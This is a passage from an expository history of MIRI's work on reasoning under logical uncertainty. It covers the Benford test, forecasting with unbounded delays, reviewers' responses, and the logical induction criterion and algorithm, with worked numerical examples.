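The rest of the proof depends on how the process tests for consistency. At stage n it looks for contradictions with proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols. It also rejects a set of sentences if there is some further sentence such that adding either it or its negation leads to a contradiction within that limit. Because of this second test, the process at late stages almost always keeps exactly one of Aₙ and "not Aₙ", and likewise for Bₙ and Cₙ. Since it has also accepted that exactly one of the three is true, it ends up with exactly one of them, so their probabilities add up to nearly 1. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent* gives a version of this proof and credits it mainly to Fallenstein.

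The algorithm is unusable in practice. Its probability for a sentence is the fraction of all possible random inputs on which the process keeps that sentence. At stage 10, each input consists of 1,024 strings of 1,024 bits, and the number of possible inputs has more than 300,000 digits. The theorem shows that the definition is achievable, which was in doubt. But it doesn't specify how long "eventually" is, so it gives little indication of how soon a reasoner with a real computer could recognise a pattern.

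### Why a digit of pi still need not get 10%

The conditions of inductive coherence all concern what is provable. A program can quickly write down the ten sentences saying that the digit of pi in decimal place 10ⁿ is a 0, a 1, and so on up to 9, and exactly one of them is true. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the third condition extends from three sequences to any fixed number, so the ten probabilities must add up to nearly 1 at late stages. As long as the reasoner can't yet compute the digit, the conditions allow a probability of 1/10 for each sentence, or 0.9 for a 7 and 1/90 for each of the others.

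A prior that favours short sentences gives each possible digit of pi a definite probability, but for reasons unrelated to pi. In one standard notation for arithmetic, 0 is a single symbol and 7 is that symbol with seven marks in front. Suppose that each extra mark halves a sentence's chance of being drawn, and that Demski's original process draws only from the ten possible claims about a digit of pi that it can't compute. The first claim drawn excludes the others, so 0 gets a probability of about 50% and 7 about 0.4%. A notation with ten equally long numerals would give each digit 10%, but neither result uses the fact that about a tenth of the known digits are 7s.

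This weakness is not limited to notation. According to *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, Demski's prior assigns a probability of about 50% to a particular number having a property, even after the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the numbers in that number's range have it. Garrabrant and colleagues accepted that a reasonable predictor should assign a 10% probability to a 7 in decimal place 10^100, but wrote that they had no reason to expect an inductively coherent predictor to do so.

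## The Benford test and learning from computed cases

Inductive coherence does not cover frequencies, such as the share of 7s among the digits of pi. Garrabrant had begun working on frequencies a year before he defined inductive coherence. In August 2014 he and Demski visited MIRI, where they discussed what probability to assign to a very late decimal digit of pi being 0. Soon afterwards, as he recalls in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he proposed a new project called the Benford test to their local research group.

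Garrabrant explains in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) that one common approach had been to assume logical omniscience and assign probabilities only to undecidable sentences. Garrabrant instead wanted a program that spends a limited time on the Nth sentence in a list and then assigns it a single probability.

### The first digit of a huge number

According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that start with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d) in many collections of numbers, which is 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. Mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow it. Six of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, start with a 1.

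Garrabrant's test uses numbers that are far too large to compute. 3↑k means 3 to the power k, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. All these numbers are powers of 3, so a sensible person who has to bet quickly on "the number with n arrows starts with a 1" would give it a probability of 30.1%. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its probabilities for these sentences converge to that figure as n grows.

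The original version of the test, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used the Ackermann numbers, the nth of which is written with n up-arrows between two n's. A reader pointed out in the comments that if n is a power of 10, the nth Ackermann number is too, so it starts with a 1. Such cases are rare enough to leave the overall frequency of leading 1s near 30.1%, but anyone who notices them should give them a probability of 100%. Garrabrant switched to powers of 3 to remove the exception.

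### Irreducible patterns

A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.30103 into the code. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, therefore required an algorithm to find the right frequency in every sequence of this kind. Their definition starts from a time limit T(N) for the Nth sentence. An infinite set of sentences is an irreducible pattern with probability p if it meets three conditions:

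1. The usual axioms of set theory prove or refute every sentence in the set.
2. Some program can recognise, within the time limit, whether a sentence belongs to the set.
3. No program that keeps to the time limit can pick out a part of the set where the frequency of true sentences stays away from p.

The third condition has an exact form. Let W be a program k bits long, and let r be the share of true sentences among the first m that W picks out. Then, for some constant c that is the same for every W and every m from 3 upwards,

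|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m.

If c is 1 and W has 20 bits, the frequency must lie within about 3.2 percentage points of p after a million sentences, and within 0.34 points after 100 million. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are more of them, so some will select a lopsided sample by chance. The bound shrinks just slowly enough for random outcomes to satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if independent tosses of a biased coin decided which sentences were true, the set would almost surely be an irreducible pattern.

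The Ackermann sentences fail the third condition because a short program can pick out the powers of 10, where the frequency is 100%. The powers of 3 are conjectured to satisfy this condition. The paper proves that the algorithm converges to p on every irreducible pattern, so the algorithm passes the original test only if the conjecture is true.

### The first algorithm to pass

The group searched for six months without finding an algorithm. One attempt followed Solomonoff, favouring short random programs that had answered all the checked questions correctly. Garrabrant wrote up the failure because he thought it instructive. In his example, the right probability was 1/3, but the winning programs copied or reversed one of their own earlier answers. Copying an answer that had already proved correct added no risk of error, whereas each fresh guess did. On new questions the copied answers were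 themselves guesses, and they led to probabilities of 4/9 or 5/9.

In March 2015 Garrabrant found a method that works. To judge the Nth sentence, it tries every probability P from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/N. It also runs through all pairs of programs X and Y that are at most log N bits long and accept the sentence within the time limit. X defines a class of similar sentences, and Y picks out part of that class as a check. For each pair, the algorithm takes the sentences up to the Nth that both programs accept and tries to prove or refute them in order, stopping at the first one it can't settle in time. Let Q be the number it settles and F the fraction of these that are true. The pair's score is the larger of

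K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)),

where K is a program's length in bits. For each P and each Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. It then takes the Y for which this lowest score is highest, and returns the P that does best in this worst case.

Suppose that X has 30 bits, Y has 20, and a tenth of 100 million settled sentences are true. For this pair, a P of 0.9 scores about 234, and a P of 0.1 scores 30, from the length of X alone. A P of 0.11 also scores 30, because its error term is only about 3, which is less than the length of X. The algorithm would need about 11 billion settled sentences to tell 0.11 from 0.1 with this pair.

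The proof that it works has two halves. Let Z be the program that recognises the irreducible pattern.

- If P is close to p, the algorithm can always choose Z as X. Whatever Y it faces, the third condition limits the gap between F and P, so the score stays below some constant C.
- If P is not close to p, take Z as Y. Any X of C bits or more then scores at least C by its length. Only finitely many programs are shorter, and with each of them the frequency settles at p. The gap between F and P therefore stays open while √Q keeps growing, and the score eventually passes C.

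The running time is at most proportional to T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N). The factor N⁴ comes from about N each of probabilities, programs X, programs Y and earlier sentences. For the thousandth sentence, this factor allows a trillion simulations. The algorithm also gets more time than the programs that test it for patterns, so it only has to handle sentences that appear random to slower programs.

The guarantee implies little about any real machine. A physical computer can settle only the first two cases in the Benford sequence, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and neither starts with a 1.

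Garrabrant called the algorithm "really hacky and ugly" and expected writing it up to be a chore. This may be partly because its score compares a program's length with a statistical error, though the two have no common unit, and the proof requires only that the scores of bad answers eventually grow without bound. He also disliked his original formulation of the problem, in which the algorithm considered one sentence a day and could not revisit it.

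The algorithm assigns each sentence only one probability, so Garrabrant and colleagues tested for convergence by adding pairs of negations to a sentence, which changes its place in the list but not its meaning. The resulting probabilities tend to 1 if the sentence is provable and to 0 if it is refutable, but may not converge if it is undecidable. They left open whether any algorithm could pass the Benford test and also converge on every sentence, and whether the limits could be coherent.

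Undecidable sentences cause another problem. Because the algorithm stops counting at the first sentence it can't settle, one undecidable sentence in a class keeps it from ever counting the later ones. *Benford Test with Gaps* extends the test to patterns that include undecidable sentences. Its author knew of no algorithm that passed, and proved that none could pass a somewhat stronger version.

### Forecasters that may abstain

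In November 2015 Garrabrant presented a much cleaner algorithm at a seminar in Berkeley. It replaces the search over X and Y with a collection of hypotheses that assign probabilities to sentences but can abstain on any day. Machine learning researchers call such hypotheses sleeping experts. A hypothesis about pi can abstain on sentences about primes, so its record reflects only the subject it covers.

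In a common version of the technique, the algorithm predicts with a weighted average of the probabilities from the hypotheses that are awake. When the answer arrives, it multiplies each of their weights by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that answer. Suppose two hypotheses with equal weights are awake for claims that a digit of pi is a 7. One always assigns probability 0.1 and the other 0.9, so the average is 0.5. If the first claim turns out false, the weights change to 0.9 and 0.1, and the next average is 0.18. After a second false claim, it is about 0.11. A hypothesis about primes is asleep for these claims, so its weight doesn't change.

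This works quickly because each answer arrives before the next prediction, but answers about long computations arrive late, and the delay grows with the size of the computation. That December Garrabrant devised a stronger version of the Benford test, which his new algorithm failed. He found a way to pass it in January 2016, using a lemma that Jessica Taylor, also at MIRI, had proved for another purpose.

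### Why late answers break the usual guarantees

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, treated the problem as online learning, in which a program makes a series of predictions and learns from the results as they come in. The standard measure of success is regret, which is the program's total loss minus the total loss of the forecaster that did best in a given set. A program is consistent if its average regret per prediction tends to zero.

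They constructed a case in which no program can be consistent. Someone tosses a fair coin and asks for one prediction before showing the result, then tosses a second and asks for ten, then a third and asks for a hundred, and so on. The loss is the squared error, so an answer of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.25, while an answer of 1 has a loss of 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Earlier tosses give no information about the current coin, so 0.5 is the best answer. Two "gamblers" also make predictions, one always heads and the other always tails. After seven coins and 1,111,111 predictions, the total losses are as follows.

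| Forecaster | Seventh coin heads | Seventh coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 277,778 | 277,778 |
| Always heads | At most 111,111 | At least 1,000,000 |
| Always tails | At least 1,000,000 | At most 111,111 |

The latest coin accounts for nine tenths of all the predictions, so whichever way it falls, one gambler has lost at most about 0.1 per prediction. No program can expect to lose less than 0.25 per prediction, so the average regret returns to at least 0.15 after every coin, however long the game lasts.

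In this game, a program that weights forecasters by their past losses will follow the wrong one. After a coin lands heads, it will assign heads a probability near 1 on the next coin. Giving less weight to later predictions can balance the influence of the coins, but any weighting fixed in advance fails in a game whose runs grow fast enough. The same problem could arise with real computations. If a chaotic component appears many times in a large physics simulation, a forecaster that guesses its behaviour correctly once will be credited with many correct predictions.

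### Sparse, independent comparisons

The gamblers gain an advantage by making many linked predictions before any answer arrives. EvOp, an algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues, removes this advantage by comparing two forecasters only on an independent subsequence, in which each prediction is made after the answer to the previous one arrives. In the coin game, that leaves at most one prediction per coin. Over 100 coins, the forecaster who always says 0.5 has a total loss of 25, while a gambler has an average total loss of 50. The chance that the gambler does at least as well is below one in a million.

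EvOp keeps a possibly infinite list of forecasters, which may abstain. It compares every pair on cases where they disagree by more than some margin, and scores each forecaster by its worst result against any rival. It adds a penalty for forecasters later in the list, so that only finitely many need checking. The forecaster being scored also gets a small allowance for each comparison, so a rival that takes longer to win must win by more. EvOp then copies the forecaster with the best score.

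The main theorem concerns Bayes-optimal forecasters, which make the best possible predictions on the evidence so far and predict only when the answer will eventually arrive. If the list contains such a forecaster for some subsequence of questions, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to the forecaster's. The proof shows that the Bayes-optimal forecaster's score almost surely stays bounded, while the score of any forecaster that keeps disagreeing with it by a fixed amount grows without limit. So EvOp can learn to give 10% to claims about remote digits of pi even if they alternate with questions about which programs halt, many of which no program can answer.

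Convergence is extremely slow. Those 100 coins require about 10⁹⁹ predictions. The general bound repeatedly applies two functions, one for the delays and one for how long forecasters go without disagreeing. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that calling their bounds weak was "an understatement".

The theorem is also about outcomes that an environment generates at random, and the digits of pi are not random. Garrabrant and colleagues expected it to carry over to sequences that look random to every forecaster with limited computing time, but they had no satisfactory definition of such sequences. The earlier Benford algorithm, though ugly, applied directly to provable and refutable sentences.

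### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covered the papers on delays and on inductive coherence, but not the Benford paper. Each of those two papers had three reviewers, two from outside and one of the funder's own advisers.

One outside reviewer of the paper on delays said that its impossibility result and its positive result were both new to the literature, but called the impossibility result trivial. If the answer to question n takes about eⁿ steps to arrive, almost all answers are missing at any time, and nobody can tell which forecaster to follow. The reviewer also found gaps in the main proof but thought they could probably be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. Soares had predicted most of the reactions, giving a 57%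 chance to a lukewarm verdict from outside reviewers and 8% to a good one, but had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect.

The same reviewer corrected the paper's account of earlier work. Other researchers had already handled unbounded delays that grow more slowly than the number of predictions, but in the coin game the delays grow in proportion to that number. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) later adapted a single agent's learning rate to unbounded delays that the agent can observe, but its estimates include a term for the number of answers still outstanding. At the end of each run of the coin game, nine tenths of the answers are outstanding.

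The other outside reviewer doubted that the coin game showed anything wrong with regret. The disagreement is about when to pick the best forecaster. If one averages each forecaster's losses over all the ways the coins might fall and then picks the best, the forecaster that always says 0.5 wins and has no regret. Under the paper's definition, one picks the best forecaster after the coins have fallen, and the winner is always a gambler. The impossibility result is correct under that definition, but it is as much a reason to change the measure as a limit on what a program can learn.

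Both outside reviewers objected to the amount of computation the algorithm requires. One found it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a shortage of it. The funder's adviser raised a problem that seems more serious. The paper assumes that the list contains a Bayes-optimal forecaster, and therefore that something which predicts small computations well will also predict large ones well. Someone who has checked a conjecture in small cases wants to know whether that assumption is true.

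The reviewers of the paper on inductive coherence were kinder about its writing and found no errors, but had similar doubts about its usefulness. One reviewer asked for natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older algorithms do not, and Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness.

Open Philanthropy described most of the work it had reviewed as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its assessment, and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

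### Two solutions that did not fit together

Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling by itself. He was interested in how hard it was to combine the two methods. MIRI had presented them similarly on 21 April 2016, when it announced that it had solved the two subproblems separately.

Each solution has a weakness that the other avoids. Suppose that "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1" belong to two different classes of claims, and that 60% of the settled claims in each class are true. EvOp may give both claims a probability of 0.6, though they can't both be true, and Garrabrant and colleagues saw no reason to expect its probabilities to be consistent with each other. An inductively coherent reasoner eventually stops making that mistake, but its probabilities may not reflect the 60% frequency.

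The two methods also had little in common. According to the announcement, neither seemed to help with the other's problem, and it was still unknown whether a single algorithm could solve both. Garrabrant had already found the central idea for such an algorithm that February, but MIRI was not yet sure it wanted to make the result public.

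## Logical induction, 2016

In February 2016, Garrabrant had the idea that joined MIRI's two partial solutions. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he recalls noticing on his walk to work that the Benford test and limit coherence were special cases of a single requirement. The requirement is that a gambler who starts with a finite amount of money, sees an algorithm's probabilities every day, and can bet at those odds whenever it likes must not be able to win an unlimited amount. One kind of gambler can do so if the algorithm fails the Benford test, and another kind can if the algorithm's probabilities don't become coherent in the limit.

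### Two ways to grow rich

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone may buy or sell shares at the sentence's current probability.

Suppose an algorithm always prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at $0.50, although only about one digit in ten is a 7. A gambler who sells one share receives $0.50 and has to pay out $1 if the digit is a 7. The average payout is about $0.10, so the gambler gains about $0.40 per sale and should be about $400 ahead after 1,000 sales.

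The gambler, however, sells a new share only after a proof has settled the previous one, so it never has more than $0.50 at stake on unsettled digits. If it sold shares in a million digits that nobody had computed, it could lose $500,000, because as far as anyone had proved, all of them might be 7s. If it kept selling without waiting, its possible loss would grow without limit.

Suppose that an algorithm prices a sentence at $0.45 and its negation at $0.35. A gambler buys one share of each for $0.80. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the gambler has gained $0.20. The gambler doesn't need to wait to learn which one is true, or even know what the sentence means. If the two prices keep adding up to less than $1, the gambler can make a similar purchase every day.

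Garrabrant told Demski and everyone at MIRI's office about the idea. Jessica Taylor was the first to see that the gamblers' bets should depend continuously on the prices, as in reflective oracles, an earlier device that lets programs reason about one another without paradox. The same day, she and Garrabrant showed how to set prices that no continuous gambler could exploit, and checked that these prices would pass the Benford test and be coherent in the limit. They and their colleagues spent the next six months tidying the theory. According to Garrabrant, the first algorithm they found already had nearly all the properties in the final paper.

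### The criterion

The precise statement has four parts.

1. A deductive process is a program that produces a growing list of accepted sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n symbols.
2. A market is a program that gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 on each day.
3. A trader is a program that writes an order for each day n, in a time that is polynomial in n. The order is a formula for how many shares to buy or sell in which sentences, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the prices makes only a tiny change in the trades.
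4. A plausible world on day n is a way of making every sentence true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the sentences accepted so far true. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus what its shares would pay there.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

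In one of the paper's examples, a market prices "1+1=2" at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share each day. Suppose the deductive process accepts the sentence on day 10. By day 9, the trader has spent $4.50, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless. From day 10 on, the shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world, so by day n the trader has gained $0.50 × n. Its losses never exceed $4.50 and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market.

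Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once the process accepts "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even though no proof will show which shares pay.

The criterion is much weaker than the classical ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker who knows the 87,653rd digit of pi can still take up to ninety cents from a reasoner who prices each value at 1/10. This doesn't count as exploitation, because knowing one digit yields only a limited profit, and exploiting the market requires a method for repeatedly finding mistakes. A long tautology may have a price below $1 for years, but not forever, because a trader could then profit by buying it every day.

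### Prices that no trader can beat

Traders see the day's prices before they trade, yet the algorithm has to choose those prices so that the trades do not make a profit. A sentence that refers to its own price shows how this can fail. Let L be the sentence "today's price of L is below $0.50". If the price is below $0.50, L is true and buyers profit. Otherwise, L is false and sellers profit. A trader that buys one share below $0.50 and sells one otherwise would therefore profit at any price.

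The continuity requirement excludes that trader. A permitted trader might buy a whole share at $0.49 and half a share at $0.495, make no trade at $0.50, and sell a whole share at $0.51. It therefore can't profit if the price is exactly $0.50. In effect, traders see prices only to a limited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for a series of sentences like L, one for each day, converge to $0.50, where no trader can tell which side of the threshold the price will fall on.

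The algorithm sets prices against one continuous trader as follows:

1. List the sentences that the trader might trade today, and start from any prices for them between $0 and $1.
2. Define a rule for adjusting the prices. It raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, but never goes past $0 or $1.
3. The rule is continuous because the trader is. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.
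4. Use those prices. If the trader still wants to buy a sentence, the price must already be $1, so the trader pays $1 for something worth at most $1. If it still wants to sell, the price must be $0, so it receives nothing for a share on which it may have to pay. Its trades that day can't gain in any world.

Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but the proof requires only that the rule be continuous. A program can't always find the exact prices, so the algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's gains over all days therefore add up to at most $1.

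A small example shows how this method combines the two kinds of knowledge that MIRI had found hard to join. Let a be the price of "the digit is a 7" and b the price of "the digit is not a 7". One trader uses only the fact that the prices should add up to 1. It buys 1 − a − b shares of each sentence, where a negative number means a sale, so it does not trade at any two prices that add up to 1. A second trader uses only the frequency of 7s and buys 0.1 − a shares of the first sentence. Together they buy 1.1 − 2a − b shares of the first sentence and 1 − a − b of the second. Both totals are zero only when a is 0.1 and b is 0.9.

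The algorithm has to withstand every efficient trader, and there are infinitely many, so it combines them into a single trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a trading firm. The firm works through a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, which includes every efficient trader, and adds one pair each day. If a program fails to write a valid order within its limit, it makes no trade that day.

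If the firm simply added up the traders' orders, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's winnings, so it runs many copies of each trader, one with a budget of $1, one with $2, and so on. It scales down a copy's order whenever the order could exhaust the copy's budget in some plausible world. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so the copy of the tenth trader with a $3 budget trades at 1/8,192 of its normal size.

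With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do the same. A fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the algorithm sets each day's prices to keep the firm's total gain below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market. The mathematician Yuan described the paper in a post that September, and the reader Oscar Cunningham pointed out in a comment that the firm is computable but not efficiently computable. The inductor therefore needs more computation than any of the traders it guards against.

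### Proving properties by inventing traders

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most properties of logical inductors by describing, for each property, a trader that would exploit any market without it. For example, they show that the price of each sentence must converge. If a price kept swinging from below $0.40 to above $0.60 and back, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least $0.20 each time without knowing whether the sentence was true.

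Another trader enforces non-dogmatism. Suppose no proof refutes a sentence, but its price falls towards $0. The trader buys one share when the price reaches $0.50, another at $0.25, another at $0.125, and so on. It spends at most $1 in total but collects an unlimited number of shares. Because the sentence is never refuted, there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth $1, so the trader exploits the market. The price must therefore stay above some positive limit.

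Like an inductively coherent reasoner, a logical inductor comes to give high prices to theorems that a fast program can list, before anyone has proved them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could reasonably trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved formula after checking many earlier ones. The algorithm starts with no information about what its sentences mean. If the basic sentences of arithmetic are numbered, it receives only information such as "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true".

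Some of the theorems concern what the inductor expects of its own future prices. One is that today's price of a sentence stays close to the average price the inductor expects it to have later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows why this isn't enough for the inductor to trust its future prices. A reasoner might price a sentence at $0.50 while being certain that it will later move the price to $0 if the sentence is true and to $1 if it is false. It expects an average future price of $0.50, as the theorem requires, but it also expects to be completely wrong. A stronger theorem rules this out. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, a logical inductor gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95% now. The supposition has to be slightly blurred, like the traders'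 view of prices, because otherwise sentences like L would make the theorem false.

A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the sentences to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. Garrabrant and colleagues return to the coin game, with its ever longer runs of linked predictions, and replace the coins with the parity of remote digits of pi. If the digits are unpredictable, 50% is the right probability for every sentence, but the share of true sentences never stops rising and falling. The calibration theorem therefore guarantees that probability and frequency match only where the frequency settles. Elsewhere it guarantees that the two come close again and again.

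### The list of desiderata

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 desiderata, properties that various writers had thought a good reasoner should have. They trace calibration to the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal and self-trust to David Hilbert, who wanted to use mathematics to justify its own methods. They cite the physicist E. T. Jaynes for the ordinary use of Bayes' theorem. They also cite the philosopher Ellery Eells, who in 1990 criticised both Garber's and Hacking's solutions, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued in 2013 that philosophers should pay attention to how long computations take.

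| A good reasoner's probabilities should | Traced to | Does the algorithm comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Come from a program | Good, 1950 | Yes |
| 2. Be coherent in the limit | Gaifman, 1964 | Yes |
| 3. Be roughly coherent before then | Good, 1950 | Yes, eventually |
| 4. Match the frequency of truth among similar claims | Savage, 1967 | Yes, eventually |
| 5. Be calibrated | Pascal | Yes, where frequencies settle |
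| 6. Avoid 0 and 1 without proof | Carnap | Yes, in the limit |
| 7. Give every consistent theory that a program can list some probability | Demski, 2012 | Yes, in the limit |
| 8. Predict observations as well as Solomonoff's method | Solomonoff, 1964 | Yes, in the limit |
| 9. Roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Jaynes | Yes |
| 10. Reflect knowledge of its own beliefs | Hintikka, 1962 | Yes, eventually |
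| 11. Reflect trust in its future beliefs | Hilbert, 1902 | Yes, eventually |
| 12. Resist Dutch books in practice | Hacking, 1967; Eells, 1990 | Yes, by design |
| 13. Approach 1 for a general law as instances accumulate | Gaifman, 1964 | No |
| 14. Take little computation | Aaronson, 2013 | No |
| 15. Concentrate on claims that matter for a decision | Savage, 1967 | No |
| 16. Give sensible answers about impossible suppositions | Philosophers since 1990 | Unclear |
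| 17. Let old evidence support a new theory | Glymour, 1980 | Unclear |

Some of these attributions are rough. In 1950 Good had already put the chance of a 7 at about 1/10, so the fourth entry could go back at least that far. More importantly, Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to satisfy only the first and twelfth desiderata, and proved that the second to eleventh follow, just as the laws of probability all follow from the ban on Dutch books. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. The evidence is fairly strong, since other people had proposed most of the ten properties for reasons unrelated to markets. It would be stronger if the list had been fixed before anyone knew which properties the criterion implied.

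### What the algorithm does not do

Sawin and Demski had already shown that the thirteenth entry, a form of the Gaifman condition, was unattainable. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic therefore never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent, even in the limit. It does learn to expect no contradiction with a proof shorter than any given computable bound. For instance, if it considers proofs of up to 10^n symbols on day n, the probability it assigns to one of them reaching a contradiction tends to 0. The remaining doubt concerns only nonstandard elements, which no calculation can reach, so it matters little for a reasoner that has to predict calculations.

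Turing showed that no program can identify every program that runs forever. When a program runs forever but this can't be proved, a logical inductor always leaves some probability that it will stop. But the inductor learns not to expect such a program to stop within any computable length of time.

The algorithm's inefficiency matters more in practice. To test one set of prices, the algorithm checks the firm's possible gain under every combination of truth values for the sentences traded that day. With 100 sentences there are about 10^30 combinations, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of price sets. Garrabrant and colleagues limited traders to polynomial time partly for mathematical convenience. Allowing only faster traders would give a quicker inductor that learned fewer patterns.

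The algorithm also cannot choose what to compute. It works through its traders and sentences in a fixed order, regardless of what anyone needs to know. Savage's bettor, who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi, could get a probability from it, but the theory would not help her decide whether another hour of computing was worthwhile. Good's type 2 rationality covered that decision but lacked the good source of probabilities that logical induction provides.

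David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, raised a related complaint in the comments on Yuan's post. He thought that one of the most interesting questions was what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, and he doubted that a theory that did so poorly on the fifteenth desideratum would help much in answering it. Following Pólya, he thought the answer lay largely in analogies. Leonhard Euler, for example, found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares by treating (sin x)/x like an ordinary polynomial, long before there was a theorem to justify doing so.

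Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who coauthored the paper, replied that a logical inductor would notice some analogies. Suppose fast programs can write out two series of hard sentences, perhaps about different kinds of mathematical object, and the nth sentences of the two series are usually both true or both false. The inductor's prices for the two sentences in each pair will converge, unless it finds a way to predict when they differ. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies matched sentences one for one, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. He added that if mathematicians make their creative leaps by a procedure that a fast program could carry out, then one of the traders uses it, and the prices must eventually be at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgments. This follows from the criterion, but it does not explain how the leaps work, because it does not identify which of the infinitely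 many programs carries out the procedure.

### Old evidence

Corfield also gave a mathematical version of the problem of old evidence. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but not that her formula yielded it. If she had assigned a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong but still giving the right area, her confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

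This is Garber's solution applied to a case where both the theory and the evidence are mathematical. A logical inductor removes one obstacle to that solution, because it can assign an intermediate probability to the claim that a formula has a certain consequence without a special symbol for implication. It is less clear that learning of the consequence would then raise the formula's probability by a sensible amount. In their conference paper, Garrabrant and colleagues write that it is unclear whether logical inductors take advantage of old evidence, and they leave the question for further research.

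The construction suggests one reason for doubt. A trader that embodies a new theory joins the firm on a certain day with a small fixed weight. Even if it fits every fact that the deductive process has already settled, it has earned nothing from them, because their prices moved before it could trade. It has to gain influence from bets on open questions. A scientist, by contrast, takes a new theory more seriously on seeing that it explains an old anomaly, without waiting for new results.

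### Where the market idea came from

Garrabrant and colleagues cite the Dutch book arguments of Ramsey, de Finetti and others as a key inspiration. They regard Hacking's approach as similar in spirit to theirs but his methods as ultimately unsatisfactory. The similarity is close, since the criterion values a trader's shares in every world that the deductive process has not ruled out, much as Hacking judged odds against personally possible cases. Hacking, however, judged a person's odds at a single moment, so he could not object to someone who gave every remote digit of pi a 90% chance of being a 7. The new criterion applies to an endless series of bets, in which someone who made that mistake would keep losing money.

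Eells, like Hacking, had wanted a weaker standard than de Finetti's. The polynomial limit on traders draws partly on Aaronson's argument that theories of knowledge should distinguish what a reasoner could work out in principle from what it could work out in a reasonable time. Together these two ideas give most of the criterion, which requires that the bookmaker, like the reasoner, have limited ability to calculate.

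Garrabrant and colleagues credit the idea of combining opinions through a market to a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who had designed a learning algorithm that bets on events. In such a market, forecasters who do well gain money and therefore influence, much as successful hypotheses gain weight in Solomonoff's method. Logical induction extends the idea to every sentence of a formal language. Most methods that combine experts require each expert to predict the outcome, but a trader in logical induction can participate knowing only that two prices are inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons the method works.

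The paper's survey of related work does not mention defensive forecasting, which one online commenter thought deserved credit as a precursor. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced this method in 2005. A forecaster faces a gambler whose bets depend continuously on the forecast, and each time chooses a probability at which the gambler cannot gain. The central step of the 2016 construction is the same, except that defensive forecasting applies it to one event at a time. The commenter's claim seems justified for the mathematics of price-setting. But defensive forecasting does not deal with logical relations among infinitely many sentences, or with answers that may take arbitrarily long to arrive, which were the problems MIRI had been working on.

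### Reception and the question of speed

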